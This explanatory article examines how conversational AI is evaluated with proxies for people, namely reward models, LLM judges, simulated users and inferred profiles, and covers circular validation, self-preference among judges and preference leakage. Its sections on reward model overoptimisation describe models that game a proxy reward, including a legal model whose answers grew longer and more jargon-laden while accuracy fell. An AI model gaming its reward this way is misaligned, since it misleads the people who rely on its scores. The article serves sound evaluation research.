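# Scoring AI against models of people instead of people

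## What is measured, and what stands in for the person

Conversational AI systems exist to serve people, so the direct way to evaluate one is to let people use it and record what they choose or how they rate it. In much published research, the researchers instead report the verdict of a proxy, meaning any model whose output replaces a person's own judgment or behaviour.

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well twenty assistants, all large language models (programs that generate text in reply to text), adapt to different users. It used 806 tasks in six domains, including health consultation, coding and travel planning. A language model played the user, following a card that the assistant couldn't see. The card described a persona, such as a patient who knows little medicine, has little time and volunteers little information. Another model then read the conversation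 and scored each need the user had expressed as 1, 0.5 or 0. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first, with an average of 91 out of 100.

No person held any of these conversations or rated one, so the results don't establish that Astra suits its users. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure whether an assistant met expressed requirements under a rubric, and they leave it to studies with human participants to establish how that relates to users' experience. The main grading model, GPT-6 Luna, was also one of the twenty assistants tested. It is an open question whether the conclusion would hold if real people took over the roles that models played.

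### The four proxies

People first supply comparisons of answers, past conversations or statements about themselves. Developers use this data to train or steer a system. Testers then hold conversations with the system, grade the results and average the grades into a published score. A proxy can stand in for people at any step after the first, and a single evaluation often uses more than one proxy.

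| Proxy | Takes in | Puts out | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A request and a response | One number | Training, choice among candidate answers, grading |
| LLM judge | Instructions, a request, one or more responses | A grade, or a verdict of A, B or tie | Grading, sometimes the making of training data |
| Simulated user | A task, a description of a user, the conversation so far | The user's next message, sometimes a final rating | Test conversations, sometimes grading |
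| Inferred profile | A person's past conversations and ratings | A short description or list of attributes | The system's own input, sometimes the judge's or simulated user's |

An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints a well-known set of instructions that tell the model to weigh helpfulness, accuracy and depth and to disregard the length and order of the responses. Testers also build safeguards into the procedure. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) present every pair of responses twice, once in each order and without the systems' names. A system wins only if the judge picks it both times, and any other outcome counts as a tie. The responses come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors see answers from two anonymous systems and vote, so each verdict can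 be compared with a human vote.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, point out that simulated users produce the user's side of the conversation and may also evaluate the result. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses them only for the conversation. A language model receives a written instruction with a customer's goal, such as changing a flight, and writes the customer's messages. The assistant being tested can look up and change records, and must follow the company's policy. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that the task's writers marked as correct. The grading rule is fixed, but the conversation leading to the grade still depends on how the simulated customer behaves.

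An inferred profile is used earlier, by the system that answers. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) divides the process into three stages. A model first extracts lasting attributes from a user's past conversations, such as being a Java developer. It then selects the attributes relevant to a new request, and finally writes an answer that uses them. A mistake at the first stage carries through to the last. If the tester also gives the same profile to a judge, the judge will reward the answer for fitting the mistake. This is circular validation, in which a check shares a source with the thing it tests and so cannot reveal an error common to both.

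### From comparisons to a reward model

Reward models need more explanation, because their scores look like measurements and are easy to misread. Training starts from pairwise comparisons: people see a request with two responses and pick the one they prefer. The usual way to turn these picks into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical formula for contests between pairs. If response A has score a and response B has score b, the predicted probability that a person picks A is

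P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).

To build the reward model, an engineer adds a small final layer to a language model so that it outputs a single number for a request and response. Training then adjusts the model to make the observed picks as probable as possible by minimising the loss, which is the average of −ln P(chosen over rejected).

Suppose 100 people compare A and B, and 75 pick A. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split, and the average loss is 0.693. If A's score is 1.10 higher, which is the natural logarithm of 75/25, the formula predicts that 75 per cent will pick A, and the loss falls to 0.562. If A's score is 2 higher, the prediction is 88 per cent, which is too confident, and the loss rises to 0.627. A model trained only on these picks would settle at a gap of 1.10, where the loss is lowest.

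The model's prediction depends only on the gap between two scores. Scores of 1.10 and 0 give the same prediction as scores of 101.10 and 100, so a high score does not by itself indicate a good answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore rejects treating the raw score as an absolute utility. It calls instead for testing how often the model picks the preferred response in comparisons outside its training data, whether its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, and what behaviour results when a system trains on its scores. It also notes that preference labels may come from AI feedback rather than from people, in which case no human is involved even in the first step.

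The votes of the 25 people who picked B narrow the gap, but the finished model still ranks A first for everyone. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, write the ordinary reward model as r(x, y), a function of request x and response y, and the personalised one as r(x, y, u), where u identifies the user. A developer can train a separate model for each person, or one shared model that also takes as input the person's identifier or a learned numerical code for it. Either way, the method needs a good number of choices from each person. Because these are expensive to collect, some researchers create artificial users as well. Personal-LLM, a dataset that Dong and colleagues use, treats eight existing reward models as its users and blends them to create more. The categories overlap here, and Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*,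 regard a reward model as essentially a simulator of users.

### Why researchers use proxies

Cost is the most obvious reason to use models in place of people. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) paid 530 people £12 an hour to compare four models in sessions that averaged 52 minutes. This took about 460 hours and £5,500 in participants' pay, before any spending on recruitment, software or analysis, and adding a fifth model would have required a new round. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also cites lower cost and less organisational overhead as advantages of simulation for testing AI agents. Speed matters too, because a team that changes its system every week cannot wait for an agency to recruit participants.

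Tests with human participants are hard to repeat exactly because people tire and learn from one session to the next. A simulated user can restart from an identical state. Deng and colleagues use this in five of their six domains, where they save the assistant's first reply and have every persona continue from it, so any differences between the conversations arise after that reply.

Privacy also limits what researchers can do with people's data. Balog and Zhai note that records of real conversations contain sensitive information, and that people outside the company holding them can seldom get access. Researchers can share artificial conversations freely. These are sound reasons to use a proxy in development, but they have no bearing on whether its verdicts are right.

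### Held-out human judgment

Checking whether a proxy for people is right requires held-out human judgments. These are choices or ratings by people that nobody used to build, train, steer or select either the AI system or the proxy.

In a study by Kirk and colleagues, 1,500 people rated responses from language models in 2023 and described what they wanted from AI. The team trained new models on those ratings and gave other models written profiles of the participants. Two years later, 530 of the participants returned, talked with four models without knowing which was which, and ranked them. Because the new models had trained on the 2023 ratings, testing them required new judgments, which the 2025 rankings provided.

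"Select" is the easiest part of the definition to overlook. A company might train ten versions of an assistant, have people rate all ten, and publish the rating of the best. No version was trained on those ratings, but the company used them to choose which version to publicize, and the winner's lead is probably partly luck. To get a fair figure, the company would need to collect new ratings for the winner alone.

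Fresh human choices are also fallible. Han and Kim have only one visitor's vote for each comparison, so when a judge disagrees with the vote, the judge may be wrong or the visitor may have unusual tastes. People also contradict one another and their own earlier answers. The fair standard for a proxy is therefore the human ceiling, which is set by how well people agree with one another and with themselves.

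### Three conclusions from one score

A score can support claims about level of performance (people succeed with this assistant on 70 per cent of tasks), ranking (assistant A is better than assistant B) or fit (A suits a given person or group). Balog and Zhai defend imperfect simulators by analogy with search engines. Standard tests of search engines use incomplete judgments of which documents are relevant, yet they tend to give much the same comparison between engines. The argument is reasonable, but it supports only claims about ranking.

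An invented example shows how the claims differ. Sixty novices and forty experts try two assistants, and so do simulated novices and experts. The figures are the share of users satisfied with each assistant.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| People: 60 novices | 90% | 50% |
| People: 40 experts | 40% | 75% |
| People: all 100 | 70% | 60% |
| Simulated users, in either group | 90% | 80% |

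The simulation's level is 20 points too high for both assistants. It gets the ranking right, and even the ten-point difference is exact, because the equal errors cancel. It gets fit wrong because it puts A ahead in both groups. Anyone who acted on it would give the experts the assistant that satisfies 40 per cent of them instead of the one that satisfies 75 per cent.

A different simulation might give A 66 per cent and B 68 per cent. These scores are much closer to the human scores, with errors of 4 and 8 points, but they rank the assistants wrongly. Judge bias is the average proxy score for a system minus the average human score for the same system. A ranking is at risk when this bias differs between systems by more than the systems differ in quality. Validating a proxy for one of the three claims therefore does not validate it for the others.

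### How to read the measures of agreement

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, identifies three widely reported measures of how well LLM judges match people: agreement rate, Cohen's kappa and correlation. The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the judge and the human give the same verdict. It is simple to understand but easily inflated. If people accept 90 of 100 answers and a judge accepts all 100, the agreement rate is 90 per cent, even though the judge missed all 10 answers that people rejected.

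Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each verdict:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In the example above, chance agreement is also 90 per cent, so kappa is 0. If the people and the judge had each accepted half of the answers, chance agreement would be 50 per cent, and the same 90 per cent of matching verdicts would give a kappa of 0.8. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) cites 0.60 as a usual minimum for strong agreement between human annotators and adds that many texts set the minimum at 0.80. These cut-offs are conventions. Kappa also depends on how ties are treated. Han and Kim keep only comparisons in which the visitor chose a side, but their judges may return a tie,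 and each such tie lowers kappa.

Rank correlation compares how people and the proxy order whole systems, whereas the previous two measures concern single verdicts. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of systems that people and the proxy put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, the share of swapped pairs is (1 − τ)/2, so a tau of 0.84 means about 8 per cent of pairs are swapped. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) uses the same conversion. Nine systems form 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.667 means six pairs are swapped. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks, and it penalises a system more heavily the further it has moved. Tau and rho are not interchangeable. If people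 rank four systems A, B, C, D and the proxy ranks them B, A, C, D, tau is 0.67 and rho is 0.80.

*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) observes that a high rank correlation is easier to reach with many systems of very different quality, because almost any judge can tell the best from the worst. Practitioners, however, usually need to choose among a few good systems. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) proposes a version of tau that counts only pairs of systems with close human scores.

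The result also depends on whose rankings are compared. Kirk and colleagues compute tau for each trial by comparing one participant's ranking of four models with the simulated ranking for that participant, then average over trials. A proxy that ranks the models correctly for the population can still average near zero if it predicts individual participants' preferences poorly. Rank correlation also cannot detect errors in the overall level of the scores, because adding 20 points to every system's score leaves tau and rho unchanged.

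## Experiments in which the proxy that steers a model also grades it

Circular validation takes several forms in tests of conversational AI. A developer may steer a system with a reward model and then grade the output with the same one. The model that judges a system may belong to the same model family, or one of the two may have been trained on the other's output. The "users" in a test may be reward models. Researchers sometimes validate a proxy on labels that another proxy made.

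### One reward model that steers and grades

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, measured what happens when a reward model grades text that it helped to produce. They mainly studied personalised reward models. A company could train a separate assistant on each user's reward model, but with many users that would cost far too much. Reward-guided decoding is cheaper because it leaves the assistant unchanged and uses the reward model to steer it while it writes.

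A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Reward-guided decoding takes the few most probable tokens and computes a combined score for each:

score(v) = log π(v | x, y) + λ · r(v | x, y).

Here x is the request, y is the text so far, v is the candidate token, π is the language model's probability and r is the reward model's score. The weight λ sets how strongly the reward model steers the text. The program adds the token with the highest combined score to the text and repeats the calculation. Suppose two tokens have log-probabilities of −0.5 and −1.2 and rewards of 0.1 and 0.9. With λ at 0.5, the combined scores are −0.45 and −0.75, so the program picks the more probable token. With λ at 1, they are −0.40 and −0.30, so it picks the token with the higher reward.

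Researchers usually choose between personalised reward models by accuracy, the share of a user's held-out comparisons in which the model scores the preferred response higher. Rezk and colleagues also computed policy accuracy, which is the same share calculated from the combined score, summed over all the tokens of a response. (The policy is the model that writes the responses.) If more accurate reward models steered the policy better, the two measures would rank the methods in much the same order.

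Ranking the methods by the accuracy of their reward models gave a different order from ranking them by their accuracy when steering a language model. On TLDR, a collection of summaries with people's preferences between them, Kendall's tau between the two orders was 0.31 for the smallest language model and 0.08 and 0.09 for two larger ones. This means the measures disagreed on roughly 35 to 46 per cent of pairs of methods, where unrelated orders would disagree on 50. On PRISM, the human ratings from 2023 that Kirk and colleagues later followed up, tau ran from 0.17 to 0.29. The reward model of one method there, PReF, was 74 per cent accurate, against 68 per cent for another method, VPL. Yet when each steered the largest language model, PReF ranked 59 per cent of the pairs of responses correctly and VPL 64 per cent.

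The exact value of tau deserves little weight, because only eight methods have both figures on either dataset, and on PRISM the team had the resources to test only one comparison per user. One method, LoRE, clearly succeeded on TLDR, with 83 per cent reward model accuracy and about 81 per cent when it steered, but accuracy is still an unsafe basis for choosing a method.

Policy accuracy is still measured on texts that already exist. To test what steered models write, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from the abstracts and titles of researchers' papers. The system reads an abstract and writes a title, which is compared with the author's real title. In the comparisons that train the reward models, the author's title counts as preferred and the title of a paper with a similar abstract counts as rejected. The team first tried using titles written by a language model as the rejected ones, but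 a simple classifier could distinguish them from the real titles by traces of machine writing. The data cover 485 authors for training and another 126 for testing, with about 49 comparisons each.

Earlier work on reward-guided decoding had graded steered output by asking the same reward model whether it beat unsteered output. Rezk and colleagues repeated that procedure and set the result beside ROUGE-1, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many single words a generated title shares with the author's. These are the results for a language model with 7 billion parameters:

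| Method | Personalised | Share of wins over the unsteered model, by the method's own reward model | ROUGE-1 against the author's title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | No | – | 45.46 |
| GenARM | No | 99.8% | 45.17 |
| Global RM | No | 99.9% | 45.96 |
| Global RM-v2 | No | 84.4% | 38.91 |
| LoRE-Alt | Yes | 96.3% | 41.07 |
| LoRE | Yes | 73.7% | 45.97 |
| VPL | Yes | 48.4% | 37.57 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | Yes | – | 48.90 |

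GenARM's reward model, built specially to score text token by token, scored the steered title higher in 99.8 per cent of cases, but the steered titles were not clearly closer to the authors' own. The steering probably did no harm either, because the deficit of 0.29 points is smaller than the spread between GenARM's training runs (0.53), and on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, GenARM scored slightly higher than the unsteered model (70.52 against 70.20).

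Global RM-v2 is the more worrying case. Its outputs won 84.4 per cent of comparisons when scored by its own reward model, while ROUGE-1 fell by more than six points and BERTScore fell from 70.20 to 68.96. ROUGE-1 varied a good deal between training runs, with a spread of 4.31 points. Self-grading doesn't always inflate results, since VPL's reward model scores showed no improvement and its titles were worse on average.

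LoRE and Global RM scored within 0.01 points of each other on ROUGE-1, although their reward models differed in accuracy by 19 points (66 and 85 per cent). Possibly the reward term hardly changed the output of either, and their small lead over the unsteered model came from the decoding procedure. Across all methods, none of the three usual measures (reward model accuracy, policy accuracy and self-graded wins) predicted ROUGE-1, and their correlations with it were all slightly negative (tau between −0.19 and −0.02).

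The best results came from a much simpler method, which retrieves some of the author's earlier examples and puts them in the prompt. It scored 3.4 points higher than the unsteered model, so the test can register an improvement. Part of that gain may be unrelated to personal style, since the examples also show the model what a paper title looks like.

Pref-LaMP also has weaknesses. No language model in the study had more than 7 billion parameters, and the only writing task was titling papers, which is very different from giving advice or holding a conversation. ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, is also a proxy. An author might be happy with "Few-shot spam detection" in place of "Learning to recognise junk mail from a handful of examples", but ROUGE-1 would score it zero because the titles share no words, and the study didn't ask authors for their opinions. A reward model can also do well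 on the comparisons without any information about the author, by favouring titles that fit the abstract, which may be why the non-personalised ones reached 85 per cent.

The team also used ROUGE-1, along with two other measures, to set λ, so ROUGE-1 is not fully independent of the steering. But this should have helped the steered systems, which makes their failure to improve harder to dismiss. The experiment shows that a reward model's scores can indicate almost total success where an outside measure indicates none. It cannot establish how often users would notice the difference.

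### Reward model overoptimisation

GenARM's result is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the standard description of the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised against them in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the assistant writes n answers and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the assistant so that it tends to write higher-scoring answers.

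They measured how far optimisation had moved the assistant from its starting point by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Writing d for its square root, they found that true reward followed these curves:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the initial gain and β the loss that later overtakes it. Setting the slope to zero shows that true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, where true reward is 1.25. The divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers. With more answers, the proxy's score would keep rising while the true reward fell.

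Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000, so it held well beyond the data used to choose it. Larger reward models and more training comparisons both reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Personalised reward models avoid this by sharing most of what they learn across users, but the part specific to one person is learned from very few comparisons, about 22 per training user in the PRISM data that Rezk and colleagues used. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), itself a proposal for personalised reward modelling, warns that such limited feedback makes a reward model easier to exploit.

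The "true reward" in these curves came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which Gao and colleagues used in place of people because human labels would have cost too much. This "gold" model labelled the training comparisons and then scored the results. The curves therefore show how one reward model departs from another. If both overrate long answers, the gold score keeps rising as answers grow longer, though people might tire of the length well before the measured peak. Gao and colleagues list this among their limitations, noting that reward models correlate with one another and that human labellers can themselves choose answers that only appear to meet their needs.

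Later work has mostly kept the substitution. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on comparisons without building a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve fitted there as well, with GPT-4's verdicts in the role of gold. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as gold and asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. They proved an upper limit:

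gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in quality between answers and p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given request. The smaller term in the brackets sets the limit, so beyond a certain point further optimisation cannot help without more data. The data limit rises slowly with more comparisons. With p at 1, going from a thousand to a million raises it by only 38 per cent. In the paper's experiments with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a curve of this shape accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in gold reward.

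*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a language model that was trained on legal questions with a proxy reward but graded against known answers, so no judge was needed. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. Of 320 held-out questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had got right before training, and improved on only 4. Its answers were 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, so a grader who went by appearances would have thought they had improved.

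A flawed proxy does not always lead to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error cancels in every comparison. The damage therefore depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the kinds of answer that optimisation produces. Fresh human comparisons during training also help. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd · log k to the final reward if the coefficients stay the same from round to round. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that such retraining slows overoptimisation, with smaller gains each time.

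Direct measurements on people are only starting to appear. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) studies how much held-out human ratings improve when a proxy is optimised, which is the quantity the gold reward models stood in for.

### Test users built from reward models

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, created the benchmark whose users are blends of reward models. They collected 10,402 requests, obtained an answer to each from eight language models, and scored every answer with ten publicly available reward models, two more than in the version that Dong and colleagues used. A simulated user is a set of ten weights, and that user's score for an answer y to a request x is the weighted sum

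R(x, y) = w₁ · RM₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀ · RM₁₀(x, y).

Zollo and colleagues draw the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. One setting controls how varied the users are. At very low values almost every user is a copy of one of the ten reward models, and at high values all users approach the same average.

In the main experiments, an assistant with 8 billion parameters saw up to five examples of a simulated user's feedback and then answered a new request. The same user's weighted sum graded the answer. Showing the assistant only the answers that the user had scored highest worked best. When a user's own history was unrelated to the new request, borrowing examples from similar users in a pool of 10,000 gave a small further gain.

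This is a fair test of whether an assistant can infer a hidden scoring rule from a few examples, since the graded request is new. It cannot show that the assistant would serve a person better. If all ten reward models score a confident tone higher, so does every simulated user, and the assistant gets a higher grade by sounding confident.

Zollo and colleagues regard their benchmark as a place to develop methods, and don't claim that its simulated users depict people faithfully. They compare it to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose tasks were artificial but led to methods that worked elsewhere. They also checked the simulated population against American opinion polls. Its answers scored 0.839 for similarity to the public's, where 1 would be a perfect match. This was higher than the score of any language model in an earlier study.

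That check barely distinguishes a good stand-in from a poor one. Measured against Black respondents, the simulated population scored 0.833 and ada, an early and weak OpenAI model, scored 0.823. The check also compares the overall spread of answers to poll questions, so it doesn't show whether any simulated user chooses between two chatbot answers as some real person would.

### Judges related to the systems they grade

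Circularity is harder to spot when the judge and the system are different models with a common origin. It is also harder to measure, because a judge that gives its own answers high marks may simply write better answers. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to separate the two explanations. Nine language models answered 596 requests and graded one another's answers as well as their own, and three trained annotators rated each answer. The team then fitted a regression which, in simplified form, is

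judge's score = constant + β · human score + γ · (1 if the judge wrote the answer) + φ · (1 if another model in its family did).

The coefficient γ is the self-preference, the extra score a judge gives its own answer when people rate two answers equally. If β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the constant is zero, a judge gives an answer that people score at 0.5 a score of 0.65 if it wrote the answer and 0.40 if another model did. By these estimates, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of related models, two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

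In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family. Models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judged pairs of answers, and no judge saw an answer it had written. For each family, the team compared the support its answers received from the related judge and from the other three. Qwen's answers received 62.0 per cent support from the related judge and 54.4 per cent from the others. For Yi, the figures were 49.7 and 42.1 per cent. The average advantage was 6.7 percentage points, ranging from 3.4 for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

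A more obvious calculation, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the rest, would have shown no bias in Yi, because Yi wrote the weakest answers and their low quality hid the bias in their favour. Quality doesn't explain the family effect, which remained as large after taking human verdicts into account on 248 items where two annotators agreed. Much of the effect seems to come from familiarity, since judges find text from their own family easier to predict, and adjusting for that reduced the effect by 61 per cent.

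An advantage of 6.7 points is large enough to change the order of closely ranked models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that relies on an LLM judge, the median gap between neighbours in the top ten was 1.09 points. The four families all date from 2024, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current models.

Models can still favor their own answers when they grade with a detailed marking scheme. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined judges that tick off separate criteria on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. A small Gemma model overestimated its own score by nearly 11 points, while the Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves or each other. The bias was lower for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify.

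A judge can also favour a system that merely trained on its writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 requests and trained smaller "student" models on the answers. The three teachers then judged contests between the students. The preference leakage score measures how much better students do before their own teacher than before the rival teacher. If a student's win rate averages 50 per cent over the two judges, a score of 23.6 per cent means that it wins 61.8 per cent of contests before its own teacher and 38.2 per cent before the other. With GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, the score depended on how close the judge was to the model that wrote the training data:

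| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so the effect is not universal. When the student learned from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers instead of from answers the teacher had written, the score fell from 23.6 to 5.2 per cent.

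Hiding which system wrote an answer offers little protection. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing. But a small classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82 per cent of the time, so the teachers had left a recognisable mark on their students' answers. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for one pair of teachers from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent.

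The leakage score compares judges only with each other, so it does not show which judge is right. Li and colleagues therefore tested GPT-4 as a judge on contests that people had already decided, in which some contestants, such as Vicuna, had been trained on GPT output. The rate at which GPT-4 wrongly favoured the related model was 17.8 points higher than the rate at which it wrongly favoured the rival. Warning GPT-4 about this bias in its instructions did not help, but a correction calibrated on a held-out set reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

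### Proxies validated on another proxy's labels

Artificial labels can enter a test that appears to rest on human data, as happened with the PReF method. PReF learns from many users' verdicts on the same pair of answers, but PRISM's participants each held separate conversations, so no pair has many verdicts. PReF's developers therefore had GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of the participants and choose on their behalf, which they disclosed. Rezk and colleagues found 1,809 pairs of answers in the resulting data, with exactly 50 simulated users each, or 90,450 labels. A method that does well on these labels has learned to predict the choices GPT-4o-mini made for the participants.

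Rezk and colleagues tested PReF on the choices that PRISM participants actually made. It predicted 62.7 per cent of them correctly, compared with 64.5 per cent for a reward model that ignored who the user was. The test did not exactly repeat the original, because they had altered PReF so that it could steer a model, and its starting procedure works less well on sparse data. Even so, the advantage of personalising did not appear when people supplied the labels.

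Research on bias has the same difficulty. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures the self-preference of LLM judges against "gold" verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. It can detect a judge that differs from these three, but not a preference they all share.

Models do share such preferences. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), language models filled in questionnaires about their own behaviour, and then LLM judges and people rated samples of that behaviour. The judges' ratings tended to match the models' self-reports, but human ratings of the same samples did not. Anyone who used only LLM judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked. On verbosity, the judges' ratings correlated with raw response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Using a panel of judges, checking that they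 agree and reversing the order of the answers all reduce the variation between judges, but they don't remove an error that every judge makes.

### Grading with a proxy that played no part in steering

People who rely on automatic grading can answer much of this by grading with a proxy that had no role in training or steering. Optimisation favours answers that the steering proxy overrates, and a separate proxy need not overrate the same ones. This helps less the more the two proxies' errors overlap.

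Suppose each proxy's score is true quality plus an error unrelated to quality, and that quality and the errors are all normally distributed with the same variance. If the steering proxy scores an answer 2 points above average, a formula from Gao and colleagues implies that, on average, 1 of those points is quality and the other is error. A second proxy whose errors are unrelated to the first's will, on average, score the answer 1 point above average, which is correct. If the two proxies' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second will give 1.5 on average. If their errors are identical, it will give 2, and the test is as circular as using a single proxy.

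In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) used six reward models to steer a small language model and had a separate, larger model grade the output against a list of what each user wanted. They conclude that a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark predicts how well it steers. The Spearman correlations were 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, compared with 0.14 or below for two earlier benchmarks. But with only six reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to pass the usual significance test, so these results are compatible with no relationship.

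In 97.5 per cent of pairs, the separate judge in that study agreed with human raters about which answer better satisfied the user's list, but the pairs were easy to tell apart. Gemini-3-Flash had written one answer to satisfy the list and the other to avoid it, and the raters gave them about 4.9 and 1.5 out of 5 for meeting it. The raters were annotators working from the same list, not the users themselves. Gemini-3-Flash also had the highest accuracy of the reward models tested on the pairs, at 72 to 76 per cent, which could reflect skill or the fact that it wrote the answers.

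Agreement is much weaker on ordinary pairs of answers. Awuni and colleagues' panel of judges matched the human consensus on 57.1 per cent of items, compared with the 42.1 per cent that always giving the most common verdict would have matched. Combining several reward models makes them harder to exploit but leaves some blind spots, according to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026).

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models directly on human ratings of personalised answers, but the models' scores had a Spearman correlation of only about 0.3 with such ratings. Strong LLM judges did no better. Part of the shortfall reflects disagreement among people, because even trained annotators agreed only moderately about which answers suited a user.

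## User studies that replace simulated users with people

Researchers can check an LLM judge by showing people the answers it graded and asking for their own verdicts. Simulated users are harder to check because what they write changes what the assistant writes next, so a person has to hold the whole conversation again with the same assistant and the same goal.

### Swapping the customer on τ-bench

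τ-bench suits this experiment because its parts are easy to separate: the simulated customer, the agent (an assistant that can change records as well as talk) and the program that checks the database at the end. On some tasks the program also checks that the agent gave the customer the required information. Researchers can hand the customer's instructions to a person and leave the tasks, the agent and the program alone. Any change in the agent's success rate must then come from the change of customer or from chance.

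Two teams replaced simulated users with people. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in tasks involving an online shop and an airline. Three separate batches of participants each covered all 165 tasks, producing 495 conversations with an agent built on GPT-5.2. The team then had 31 language models play the customer with the same agent.

*Lost in Simulation* used fewer tasks and a wider range of people. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each completed four of 18 shop tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers recruited about 40 people for each of nine groups based on country, dialect and age, except for one group, for which they found only 22. In one task, participants had to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, but exchange only the thermostat if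 the shop had no suitable keyboard.

### Calibration error

An overall success rate can hide errors that cancel out. Both teams therefore grouped the tasks by difficulty and computed the calibration error, which is the average gap between the two success rates across the groups:

calibration error = Σ w(g) · |s(g) − h(g)|.

Here s(g) is the agent's success rate with simulated users in group g, h(g) is its success rate with people, and w(g) is the group's share of the total. These invented figures show the calculation:

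| Tasks | Share of total | Success with simulated users | Success with people | Gap in points | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.3 | 10% | 30% | 20 | 6 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 60% | 50% | 10 | 4 |
| Easy | 0.3 | 90% | 80% | 10 | 3 |

The calibration error is 13 points, even though the overall success rates are nearly the same, at 54 per cent with simulated users and 53 per cent with people. Comparing only the overall rates would therefore miss nearly all of the error. The gap between the overall rates can never be larger than the calibration error.

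### How much simulated customers raised the success rate

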